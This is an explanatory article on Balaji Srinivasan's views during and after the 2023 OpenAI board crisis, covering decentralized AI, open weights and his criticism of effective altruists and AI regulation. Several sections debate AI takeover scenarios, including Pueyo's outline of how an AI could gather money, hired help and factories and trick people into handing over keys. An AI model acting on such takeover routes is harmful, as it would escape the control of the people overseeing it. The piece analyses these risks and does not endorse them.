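# Balaji Srinivasan on effective altruism and the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

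## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who is Balaji Srinivasan?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in the job, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him had lost their seats. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and writer, concluded from the episode that AI should not depend on one company, one board or one government. Over the following weeks he also attacked people who want the state to police AI, especially effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good. Two of the directors who fired Altman had worked in that movement.

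### How a charity came to control the company

Altman, Elon Musk and several others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter piece from the Monday of the crisis, the founders had also considered a government project but saw no feasible way to start one. They rejected an ordinary venture-backed startup because they did not want a single profit-seeking firm to hold a superintelligence.

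OpenAI's researchers had noticed that larger language models predict text better, but the computing needed to train the models they now wanted cost more than a charity could easily raise. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors kept control of both organisations. They could hire and fire the chief executive, and they alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

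Investors knew that OpenAI put its mission before profit. Its website advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to a clause reproduced by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring. But OpenAI needed more money for each larger model, and Understanding AI points out that this gave Microsoft practical leverage despite these terms. By October 2023 investors valued the business at about $80 billion, and OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would value it at $86 billion.

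In a Harvard law journal article on the affair, Fan and Nguyen name the six people on the board that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Three other members, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had left earlier in the year, and the remaining six had failed to agree on successors. With six members, four votes made a majority, and OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

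OpenAI has since changed this structure through a recapitalization completed in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control of the for-profit and held equity worth about $130 billion.

### The five days

Altman learned of his removal on a video call around midday on Friday, 17 November. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had made the decision without Brockman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before, and Microsoft got one minute's notice. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. It gave no example. The company named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman, the chair, from the board, though he was supposed to stay on as an employee. He resigned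 within hours, and three senior researchers left with him.

Over the weekend, investors, executives and Microsoft pressed the board to reverse its decision. The blogger thezvi's compilation of facts, *OpenAI*, lists two deadlines for the directors to resign, 5 p.m. on Saturday and 5 p.m. on Sunday, both of which passed without their resignation. The press reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign, but the talks stalled over who would replace the directors and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices on a visitor's badge to negotiate, and by then Murati was trying to rehire him. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear had previously run the streaming site Twitch and had publicly favoured slowing AI development.

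Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded within hours, announcing shortly before 3 a.m. New York time on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. Later that morning Sutskever, who had helped bring about the firing, wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

He also signed the staff letter circulated that day. It demanded that every current director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. thezvi first recorded 505 signatories out of 770 employees, then a later claim of about 650. The final figure was 745, roughly 97 per cent of the staff.

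Late on Tuesday, 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. He was back as chief executive on the 22nd, replacing Shear, who had held the post for about two days. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director who remained from the old board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

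During this time the directors gave almost no public explanation, leaving others to supply the commentary. According to thezvi, investors and founders on X condemned the board almost unanimously, and many predicted that the affair would permanently discredit effective altruism and concern about AI safety in general.

### Effective altruism and the two directors

Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to work out where money or effort will do the most good, and then try to direct it there. They often choose causes that other donors neglect. One was the danger that very capable AI might arrive before anyone knew how to control it, and the movement's donors were funding research on this well before ChatGPT existed. Not everyone who fears this outcome is an effective altruist. Sutskever was deeply worried about it and co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems,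 but neither Platformer nor Understanding AI reports any tie between the movement and either him or D'Angelo.

Most of Toner's and McCauley's documented ties to effective altruism run through Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to the movement and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years, and one of its executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board. He resigned to avoid a conflict of interest because his wife had left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found a rival, Anthropic. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, replaced him. Her research centre, CSET, had started with a $55 million grant from the foundation. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates effective altruist nonprofits and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Understanding AI, which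 set out these connections during the crisis, found nothing improper in them but said the events were hard to understand without them. The connections don't show why either director voted as she did, and two votes out of six could not have removed anybody.

Effective altruism already had a bad reputation. Its most famous adherent had been Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had said he was getting rich as fast as possible to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that he had defrauded customers of billions of dollars. A jury convicted him about two weeks before the board fired Altman in November 2023. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* notes that many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism because of him. Critics who blamed effective altruists for the trouble at OpenAI therefore had an audience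 ready to believe them.

### Srinivasan's career and *The Network State*

Srinivasan trained as an electrical engineer at Stanford, where he later taught statistics and bioinformatics. In 2007 he co-founded Counsyl, which tested prospective parents for genes that could cause more than a hundred inherited diseases in their children. Myriad Genetics bought the company in 2018 for $375 million. In 2013 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley.

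From then on, most of his business was in cryptocurrency. In 2013 he co-founded a bitcoin-mining startup that raised over $116 million and later became Earn.com, a service that let strangers pay people in cryptocurrency to answer their emails. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, bought Earn.com in 2018 and made Srinivasan its first chief technology officer. He left in 2019. He also helped found Coin Center, which lobbies on cryptocurrency policy. In December 2023, just after the OpenAI crisis, he launched a venture fund whose backers included Coinbase's chief executive.

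Srinivasan's holdings give him a financial interest that bears on his commentary. Several projects for decentralized AI, meaning AI that many independent parties can build, run and change, use blockchains to coordinate the work and pay for it in crypto tokens. An investor with his holdings could therefore expect to gain if the public lost faith in centralized AI companies. But he had already been arguing against central control for a decade when the OpenAI crisis began.

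Srinivasan's case for exit goes back to a 2013 talk, "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit", in which he urged the technology industry to build a society outside the reach of American institutions. He borrowed his terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people can respond to a failing institution by staying and trying to reform it, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. Srinivasan prefers exit, and his book *The Network State* (2022) describes how to do it. A community first forms online around a shared purpose. Its members then pool money to buy land in various parts of the world, link these sites over the internet, and grow until existing governments grant the community diplomatic recognition. Venis (2026), in *No Country for Tech Bros*, calls Srinivasan "the public face of Silicon Valley secessionism".

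He has tried part of this in practice. In 2024 he opened the Network School, a residential community for entrepreneurs and engineers in Forest City, a development in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Malaysian government closed it in July 2026, citing administrative violations, soon after a public row over claims that it had hosted Israelis, whom Malaysia does not admit. Ang (2026), in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*, reported the school's move to Kazakhstan. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) concluded that a would-be digital state still depends on the government of the land it occupies. Anyone who hopes to put AI out of a government's reach could face the same difficulty, since the computers have to be located somewhere.

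### What survives of his commentary

Srinivasan publishes a lot, but the record of what he said about OpenAI is thin. He posted about the firing on X during the crisis, but these posts are known mainly through other people's accounts. The fullest is CoinGape's *Balaji Srinivasan Calls for Decentralized AI After Sam Altman’s Termination* (2023), a short item in the cryptocurrency trade press from 18 November, the day after the firing. It paraphrases nearly all of what he wrote and quotes only one sentence. It is also careless in places. It reports that the board fired Brockman along with Altman, when the board had removed Brockman as chairman and director but left him his job, which he then quit. The article is decent evidence of the thread's gist but weak evidence of its wording.

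A second trace comes from Daniel Miessler's newsletter that weekend, in which he credited Srinivasan with dividing the people in the dispute into "Accelerators" and "Decelerators" and recommended his analysis as "pretty good". The numbered theory of the firing later in the newsletter is Miessler's own, though readers could easily mistake it for Srinivasan's.

The only long first-hand source is a podcast interview of more than two hours, The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. Its web page is dated 1 January 1970, evidently a software default, but Srinivasan gives the date of the conversation as 11 December 2023 and mentions Google's Gemini model, released that month, as new. The transcript contains errors (Counsyl appears as "Council"), so some words may not be Srinivasan's. The host, Nathan Labenz, opens with a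 summary of Srinivasan's views and disagrees with some of them. The summary is in Labenz's words except where he says he is quoting.

The interview took place nineteen days after Altman's return. By then newspapers had reported that senior OpenAI staff had complained to the board about Altman's conduct, which few people outside the company could have known on 18 November. Srinivasan's December remarks are therefore poor evidence of what he thought on the weekend of the firing.

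## What did Srinivasan say during the crisis, and would decentralized AI solve the problem?

Secondhand accounts record some of what Srinivasan wrote in three posts during the week of the crisis. CoinGape covered a thread on Saturday, 18 November, and a reader of Tomas Pueyo's newsletter summarised the other two posts in a comment. Their ID numbers, which on X encode the time of posting, date them to 19 and 21 November, before OpenAI announced Altman's return. The summary omits arguments that the reader considered weaker.

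### The thread of 18 November

In the thread, Srinivasan complained that centralized AI is opaque and open to manipulation. He also called it a single point of failure, meaning a part whose loss brings down the whole system, and warned that what had been done to Altman could be done to any OpenAI customer. He linked to recent work on decentralized AI. In the one sentence CoinGape quotes, he asked for "sovereignty of the company, decentralization of technology, and independence from statist ideology".

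Only the middle demand has much to do with the firing. OpenAI's directors removed Altman under the company's bylaws, and no government is known to have taken part. Even a fully sovereign company can have a board that dismisses its chief executive. The article doesn't explain the phrase "statist ideology". Srinivasan may have meant the wish to have governments police AI, which he attacked at length in December.

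Neither CoinGape nor Pueyo's reader mentions effective altruism. Miessler's own theory of the firing does, and others blamed effective altruists by name that weekend. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, quoted Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous account that promotes effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement for advancing technology and markets as fast as possible. Beff Jezos predicted that nobody would trust "EAs and Doomers" again and told companies to choose boards friendly to e/acc. Andreessen, a co-founder of Srinivasan's old venture firm, posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread with a similar message. The surviving accounts of Srinivasan's posts that week don't show that he agreed with them, though he may well have.

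The investor David Sacks proposed a different remedy from Srinivasan's. According to Lichtenberg, Sacks wanted founders and investors to replace the directors, and he wanted the nonprofit to become an ordinary corporation. This would have changed who could fire Altman, but OpenAI's customers would have been just as dependent on one board.

### Did the firing put customers at risk?

CoinGape's paraphrase omits some of the steps that connect Altman's firing to the risk for customers. OpenAI kept the weights of its best models, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves, on servers it controlled. Customers sent requests over the internet and received answers, but never held a copy of the model. Whoever controlled OpenAI could therefore change the model, raise its price, rewrite the terms of use or withdraw it. In November 2023, four directors were able to take control from the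 chief executive without warning. If the weights had been public, customers could have run the model on their own machines or paid any hosting company to run it, and OpenAI's board could not have taken it away from them.

This is a sound argument about dependence, but the firing is an odd example of it. The board could dismiss Altman because he was its employee. Customers were a source of revenue the company needed, and the directors gave no sign of wanting to cut them off. ChatGPT stayed in service under both interim chief executives. Cryptocurrency developers were especially likely to sympathize with Srinivasan, but after more than 500 employees had threatened to resign, Blockworks' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI exit won’t stop the use of ChatGPT* reported that these developers were still using the product and that decentralized AI projects did not seem ready to replace it.

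The danger to customers that week came from the staff letter. If nearly all of OpenAI's employees had left for Microsoft, OpenAI would have kept its weights and servers but had almost nobody to maintain them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology offered some protection, since a second company had rights to the models, and public weights would have offered more. But public weights would only have preserved the existing model. Somebody would still have had to train the next one, and OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money because training was so expensive.

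A business that fears losing its AI supplier also has the cheaper option of using two. The technology writer Om Malik made this point on the same day as Srinivasan's thread, apparently independently. Malik (2023) advised companies with larger ambitions to look beyond a single vendor, "whether it’s OpenAI or Anthropic", and added that an open-source approach would lead to a better future in the long run. A second closed supplier protects a customer if one company collapses, but not if every supplier refuses to serve that customer or the customer's government forbids the service. Those are the cases where Srinivasan's remedy has an advantage.

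Ordinary technical faults can expose the same dependence. Altman gave an example in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an interview with John Collison of the payments company Stripe. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had gone down inside OpenAI, and people there wondered what they would do if they could no longer write code themselves. No board decision caused the outage, and OpenAI already owned the weights, so open weights would not have helped unless somebody had already set up a second copy and kept it running.

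### Why Srinivasan expected many AIs

In the posts of 19 and 21 November, Srinivasan turned from OpenAI's customers to the larger worry that the first superintelligent AI might seize control of the world. According to Pueyo's reader, he argued that China's existence alone means there will be at least two such AIs, and that the physical world has enough friction to stop the first from taking over before others arrive to counterbalance it. By then, private keys, the secret numbers that authorise digital transactions and commands, would probably control everything of value, and even an AI would find them hard to break. In his view, the best approach to alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, would be several open-source AIs that compete and cooperate.

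These claims depend on one another. A Chinese AI that arrives a year after the American one can't check it if the American one needs only a month to take over. Friction has to slow the first AI until rivals arrive, and the keys have to limit what it can take in the meantime.

On The Cognitive Revolution in December, Srinivasan explained why an AI would struggle to survive without people. He had once built a genome-sequencing laboratory with industrial robots and knew how hard it is to use software to move physical things. He said an AI on its own would need to mine ore, build data centres and generators, and defend them all. This would take hundreds of millions of internet-connected robots, which did not exist.

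Srinivasan thought an AI that used people instead of robots would run into the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when they have interests of their own. Each person can gain or lose, so there are four combinations for one boss and one worker, and 2<sup>n</sup> for *n* people, which is more than a million for a group of twenty. Many of these combinations give somebody a reason to defect. Srinivasan considered an army of robots a much more serious threat than an army of human followers because robots have no such reason.

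He also argued that a superintelligence could not plan everything in advance, however long it thought, because small errors in measuring the starting conditions of a chaotic system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. This is correct, but the AI's opponents face the same limit, and to beat them it would only need to forecast a little better or react faster.

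The other limit is cryptography. An AI can fake a photograph, but to forge a digital signature it needs the private key or a way to solve a very hard mathematical problem. In the interview, Srinivasan acknowledged that some of this protection would fail if somebody proved that P equals NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. He was less careful later, when he wrote in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that AI "provably" cannot solve cryptographic equations. The security of commonly used signatures rests on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard.

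### Pueyo's objections

Pueyo replied to his reader that an AI could do a great deal before it needed a robot. It could open companies, bank accounts and brokerage accounts online, trade, and hack into other people's accounts. It could hire remote workers and send blueprints to Chinese manufacturers, who would make the parts and ship them. Once it had its own factories, starting with general-purpose robots, it would no longer depend on hired help. Pueyo thought this might take only months, and by then the AI might already control the digital world and have eliminated any competing AI.

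This is a good reply to the argument about human followers. Srinivasan told The Cognitive Revolution that an AI could physically harm people in only two ways, through a "hypnotized" human or through a drone. He left out the contractor who does a job for money without knowing what it is for. A factory can fill an order without sharing or even knowing its customer's goals, so most of the million combinations no longer matter. But Pueyo gave no evidence for his estimate of months. Banks freeze accounts and suppliers deliver late, and rivals and governments would have time to notice an AI placing such orders.

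Pueyo's second objection was that cryptography is only as strong as the people who hold the keys. If an AI can trick someone into handing over a key or approving a payment, it doesn't need to solve any equation. By December, Srinivasan had partly answered this by saying that cryptocurrency had finally taught hundreds of millions of people to keep a key both secure and available, because they lose their money if they fail at either. But people with a strong motive to be careful can still be deceived, and a valid signature shows only that someone used the key, not necessarily its owner.

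Evidence from 2026 supports Pueyo here. According to an International Monetary Fund blog post from May, excerpted by the competitive debate site DebateUS, even people without expertise could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find and exploit security holes in all the major operating systems and browsers. Altman told Cheeky Pint in October that he expected people to find many more serious flaws as they used AI to examine existing code, including old code that nobody had examined this way. An attacker who takes over the computer where a key is stored can often use the key without breaking it. The same models can also help defenders find the flaws first, and Altman described startups that hope to rebuild routers, operating systems and applications from scratch. Until they succeed, keys are a weaker barrier than Srinivasan suggested.

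### Would open copies keep each other in check?

Srinivasan calls his alternative to a single dominant AI "polytheistic". He told The Cognitive Revolution that writers on AI risk had unknowingly modeled AI on the vengeful God of the Abrahamic religions. Their best-known thought experiment has an AI turn everyone into paperclips. He expected AIs to be more like the Greek or Hindu gods, with American, Chinese, Indian and other AIs each tended by engineers from its own culture. He argued that spreading the technology would be safer because nobody has an advantage if everybody has an AI.

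He also offered a more technical reason to publish weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. Srinivasan suggested that this could reveal "power words" that would shut down a hostile AI, though he called the idea a conjecture. Labenz, the host, mentioned that researchers at FAR AI had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would easily defeat. For Srinivasan's idea to work, the defender would need the weights of the particular AI causing trouble and a way to get the input to it. Someone who had retrained a public model in private might have removed the weakness. Open weights also help attackers because, as Labenz pointed out, they make it easier to get around a model's safeguards.

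Srinivasan's reassurance about the off switch is harder to reconcile with decentralization. He argued that an AI could not spread as a virus for long, because Apple, Google or Microsoft could push an update to a billion devices and kill it. That defence depends on a few very centralized companies. He named Bitcoin as the closest thing to a system that nobody can turn off, and noted that it still needs millions of people to keep it going. Decentralized AI is supposed to be similarly hard to turn off. This would stop a board from shutting down a dangerous model as well as a useful one, and the people running the dangerous model may not want to shut it down themselves.

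Labenz challenged this by comparing it to laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He asked whether the answer to badly run laboratories was to send a kit to every home. Srinivasan agreed that one bad option doesn't make its opposite good, then returned to the failings of the American government, which he considered the worst option of all. His reply left open whether defenders could keep up once everyone had the tools to attack.

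Some writers who share much of Srinivasan's outlook have taken the question more seriously. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, argued that an open, decentralized network is probably safer than AI locked inside a company or government laboratory. But he saw a problem if people could easily "fork" the system, copying it and taking it in another direction, and he looked for a cryptographic way to make this difficult. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considered many AIs more likely than a single dominant one because the gaps between competitors are narrow, hardware limits how fast any AI can improve itself, and weaker AIs can form coalitions against a leader. In Millidge's view, having many AIs would also let people learn from mistakes, whereas a single dominant AI would have to be aligned correctly the first time. But Millidge also recognized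 that competition could gradually erode the values people had given their AIs, that the AIs could fail to coordinate, and that they could copy themselves until they exhausted the available resources. Whether the balance between AIs holds depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage in cyberwarfare. Srinivasan's case requires defence to have the advantage, and the software flaws that AI found in 2026 make this uncertain.

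### Open-weight models in late 2026

Srinivasan returned to the subject in a July 2025 interview with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and in his essay on polytheistic AI. He now presented the existence of many AIs as an observation, writing that models from many factions had converged on similar capabilities and that the best one had no huge lead. He thought AI was having a decentralizing effect because there were so many AI companies, small teams could do more, and good open-source models kept arriving.

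Much of this still held at the end of 2026. In November the programmer Simon Willison reported running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop and using it to interpret model weights. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes if each is compressed to four bits. Alibaba cannot take back a copy once someone has downloaded it. Srinivasan's remedy exists and costs little for work that such a model can do.

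Open-weight models failed at some of the hardest work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in his newsletter Import AI in which an AI agent had to work out the thermal properties of a material sample using a simulator. The simulator might be too coarse, physically wrong in ways hidden from the agent, or sound but fed with uninformative data. When the simulator lacked real physics, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models succeeded at their highest reasoning setting, and open-weight models failed. This was a single test, reported by someone with a stake in one of the winners, but it shows a gap that matters to customers. In late 2026, a laboratory that needed such work had more than one supplier to choose from, but each was a company with a board that could change its terms.

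By October 2026, Altman had also come out against a single superintelligence, as the title of the Cheeky Pint interview shows. He and Srinivasan therefore both oppose a monotheistic future, but several superintelligences could exist without any being open. Competition between closed companies would address the fear of one all-powerful AI, but it would not remove the dependence on company boards that Srinivasan complained about during the crisis.

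### Does a human still have to do the prompting?

Much of Srinivasan's confidence rested on the idea that AI is "amplified intelligence", a tool that makes its user more capable and does nothing without one. When Labenz described an AI that matched Elon Musk's abilities and that anyone could copy, Srinivasan replied that a human would still be typing things into it. Labenz answered on The Cognitive Revolution that this was already only partly true. People could give a language model a goal and run it in a loop where it planned, acted, looked at the result and planned again. These "proto-agents" usually got stuck, but Labenz thought they needed only better models. He also cited a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical diagnoses in which the AI alone did better than doctors working with it.

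Srinivasan held to his view in 2025, with some concessions. He wrote that AI worked "middle-to-middle", meaning that a person had to write the prompt at one end and check the result at the other. Agents at the time could not set complex goals or properly verify their own output, though he added that these limits might be overcome.

Agents had made a good part of this outdated by late 2026. In the test Clark described, the strongest models did well because they measured for themselves where the simulator was accurate. Srinivasan had assigned that kind of verification to the human at the end of the process. Cheeky Pint's summary of the Altman interview mentions "massive agent swarms" and describes containing superhuman models as an unsolved safety problem. A person may still choose the overall goal, but one instruction can now start a long chain of work in which no human writes the intermediate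 prompts.

Srinivasan's physical argument has held up better, because AI still depends on people to build its chips and supply its power. But he was describing current conditions and never claimed that this dependence was permanent. Altman and Collison discussed using robots to expand future gigawatt-scale data centres, which is part of the work Srinivasan had said an AI would have to do without people before it could live on its own.

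## What is Srinivasan's case against effective altruists and government control of AI?

During the crisis, Srinivasan called for independence from "statist ideology". He explained his objections to state control on The Cognitive Revolution podcast on 11 December. He argued that governments are bad at preventing disasters, and that asking them to make AI safe would instead let officials decide who may build and run it. He directed most of this criticism at safety advocates in general. He named effective altruists only once in more than two hours, when he suggested that some of them were heading towards terrorism.

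### Why he thinks safety means control

Srinivasan expected AI to undercut lawyers, doctors, journalists and bureaucrats, because someone in India with an Android phone and a chatbot could now do some of their work for far less. Many of these professionals have licences or unions that keep cheaper competitors out. He called them part of "blue America", meaning the Democratic-leaning part of the country, and predicted that they would demand protection and that warnings about dangerous AI would help them get it. He said of the officials who listened to such warnings, "They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control." He called the people who sincerely took the warnings to Washington "useful idiots", a phrase he credited to Lenin, though nobody has found it in Lenin's writings.

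Srinivasan gave no example of officials using a safety advocate in this way, but cited the government's record instead. He said the United States had credibly been accused of funding the virus behind COVID-19 and had risked nuclear war with Russia over Ukraine, and that nobody had been held accountable for either. American grant money did reach the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but whether the virus came from a laboratory is still disputed. If it did, that is a reason to distrust governments, but also to control dangerous research more strictly.

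Srinivasan was right that many safety advocates want the state involved. Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to effective altruism, later argued that companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under pressure for profit, and that governments should regulate AI. Srinivasan objects to what he thinks a government would do with that power.

Near the end of the interview, Labenz asked whether tribal loyalties were distorting people's judgement of AI. Srinivasan answered that tribe had to come first, because it determines which laws bind you, and a law means nothing without "guys with guns" to enforce it. He compared governments to startups, where ten founders may pitch a social network in the same words but only one builds Facebook. He could imagine a government competent enough to handle AI, but he did not think the American government was. He said that letting it regulate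 AI was like asking the Soviet Union to regulate the internet in 1989. He showed Labenz a chart of federal interest payments overtaking defence spending and asked how long that government had left.

Srinivasan argued that a government this weak could still stifle AI wherever it ruled, because it would have "more power over fewer people", while China and the decentralized world went ahead. That is consistent, but it assumes Washington's reach was already small. In 2023 most of the leading AI companies were American, and a heavily indebted government can still enforce its laws on companies within its borders.

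### The nuclear precedent

Srinivasan's main historical example was nuclear technology. The United States got the weapons, he said, but not nuclear power on the scale it could have had. He blamed fear-driven rules from the 1970s, especially the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". In his account, this principle has no natural stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can call more spending on safety reasonable, until it is no cheaper than any other source.

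This argument has some merit. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. But regulation was not the industry's only problem. American utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. The country still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power. France gets about two thirds, from reactors that a state-controlled utility built under a government-directed programme. France also has nuclear weapons, so government control does not always lead to nuclear weapons without nuclear power.

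Government control can also shrink, as it did with nuclear power. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors, but in 1954 it allowed private companies into the industry. The stricter rules Srinivasan objects to came later.

### What happened to the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold?

Srinivasan cited an executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, six weeks before the interview, as an example of a small AI rule that would grow. He called it the beginning of a "software FDA", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. He also once called it a "compute ban". He expected the fear of killer AI to lead to a million rules about who could set up a server.

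The order required companies to notify the government if they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

The threshold was high for its time. A top AI chip in 2023 could do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a long training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have needed about 290 days to reach the threshold. No publicly known model had used that much computing.

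Srinivasan had anticipated this objection. He said the first income tax form was also simple, and only the very rich had to worry about it. The comparison is partly fair. The federal income tax of 1913 reached only a small share of Americans, and by the end of the Second World War most workers paid it. But Congress had also introduced an income tax during the Civil War and let it lapse in 1872, so a narrow rule doesn't always expand. A threshold like this one could reach more developers even if no official changed it, because more of them would cross a fixed line as computing gets cheaper.

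The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so federal regulation of AI shrank instead of expanding as predicted. States still adopted the order's threshold. California used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a "frontier" model in a law of September 2025, and New York used the same figure in a law its governor signed that December. California's law goes further than the order did. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and can be fined for violations. But the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and neither state adopted the essential feature of an FDA, which is requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model.

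Srinivasan can fairly claim that the order set a precedent that spread in Democratic states, where he said regulation would take hold. But two years later, it had produced disclosure rules and nothing close to the system of approvals he predicted.

### Vengeful gods and terrorists

Srinivasan complained that scenarios in which AI kills everyone assume a vengeful god, and he called them "extremely theoretical". He directed both complaints at "AI safety guys" but named only Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom he said he liked. Yudkowsky is best known as a founder of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism but is a separate movement.

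Srinivasan offered some real evidence that the scenarios are too theoretical. He pointed to the difficulty of building and controlling robots, and to nanotechnology, which a superintelligence uses to kill people in some scenarios. Physicists and engineers had sketched self-replicating molecular machines decades earlier, but as far as he knew, nobody had built one. He took this as a sign that the calculations had missed some obstacle. That is a good reason to doubt any scenario that needs such machines to appear quickly.

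He was less convincing about engineered viruses. He said evolution had made the human immune system very good at fighting new viruses. Later in the same interview, he blamed the American and Chinese governments for killing millions of people with a novel pathogen, which, if true, undermines his reassurance about the immune system.

Srinivasan based his complaint about religion on an analogy between gods and AIs, arguing that Indians, who are used to many gods, find it easier to imagine many AIs. Religious background might explain why some writers picture one dominant AI, but their prediction could still be correct.

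Srinivasan thought an AI might hurt people through a "hypnotized" human. He called such a person an AI terrorist, "which is kind of where some of the EAs are going, in my view". He later said that "pause AI people", who want development halted, were one step away from this, and compared the result to al-Qaeda and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He named no person, plot or threat. The comparison is also confused, because his imagined terrorist worships an AI and follows its orders, while the people he was accusing want to stop companies from building such an AI.

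### Labenz's reply

Labenz called himself a techno-optimist and a libertarian on most issues, and he found much of Srinivasan's political analysis plausible. But he objected that it seemed to assume AI would not become extremely powerful or hard to control. If within ten years AI could think faster than people, do whole jobs and perhaps run technology companies, he argued, then arguments about regulators and professional licences would be little help in predicting what came next. He pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they expected roughly this kind of AI, and asked Srinivasan how likely he thought it was.

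Srinivasan gave no probability and instead cited physical and mathematical limits on AI that he thought made a takeover unlikely for a long while. His argument has to rest on those limits, because the American government's failings have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and an incompetent government can still be right to worry. If he is right about Washington, then somebody else should deal with the danger, or people should look for technical protections. He did suggest that safety should mean being able to turn an AI off and keep it from controlling drones.

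Labenz also described a slower danger that doesn't require AI to be a vengeful god. People have wiped out most recently extinct species by taking over their habitat, and seldom by hunting them. AI systems that ran more and more of the economy could do something similar to people. He credited a version of this scenario to Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. As he told it, production comes to centre on AI over years or decades, and people gradually lose control of it.

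Srinivasan agreed that something along these lines would happen, at least in the form of "massive economic disruption". He compared it to the decline of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of Americans in 1900 and employs very few today. Their real disagreement was over this comparison. Former farmers found other work because people could do things that tractors could not, but Labenz was worried about a time when machines might be able to do everything people can.

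Labenz also corrected the idea that safety advocates all want to keep AI closed. He said that most of them now thought the release of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of July 2023, had been good for safety research. Srinivasan objected that they had opposed it, and Labenz replied that some had and some hadn't. Many of them were worried instead about the release of much more capable models later on.

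### Other technologists' attacks

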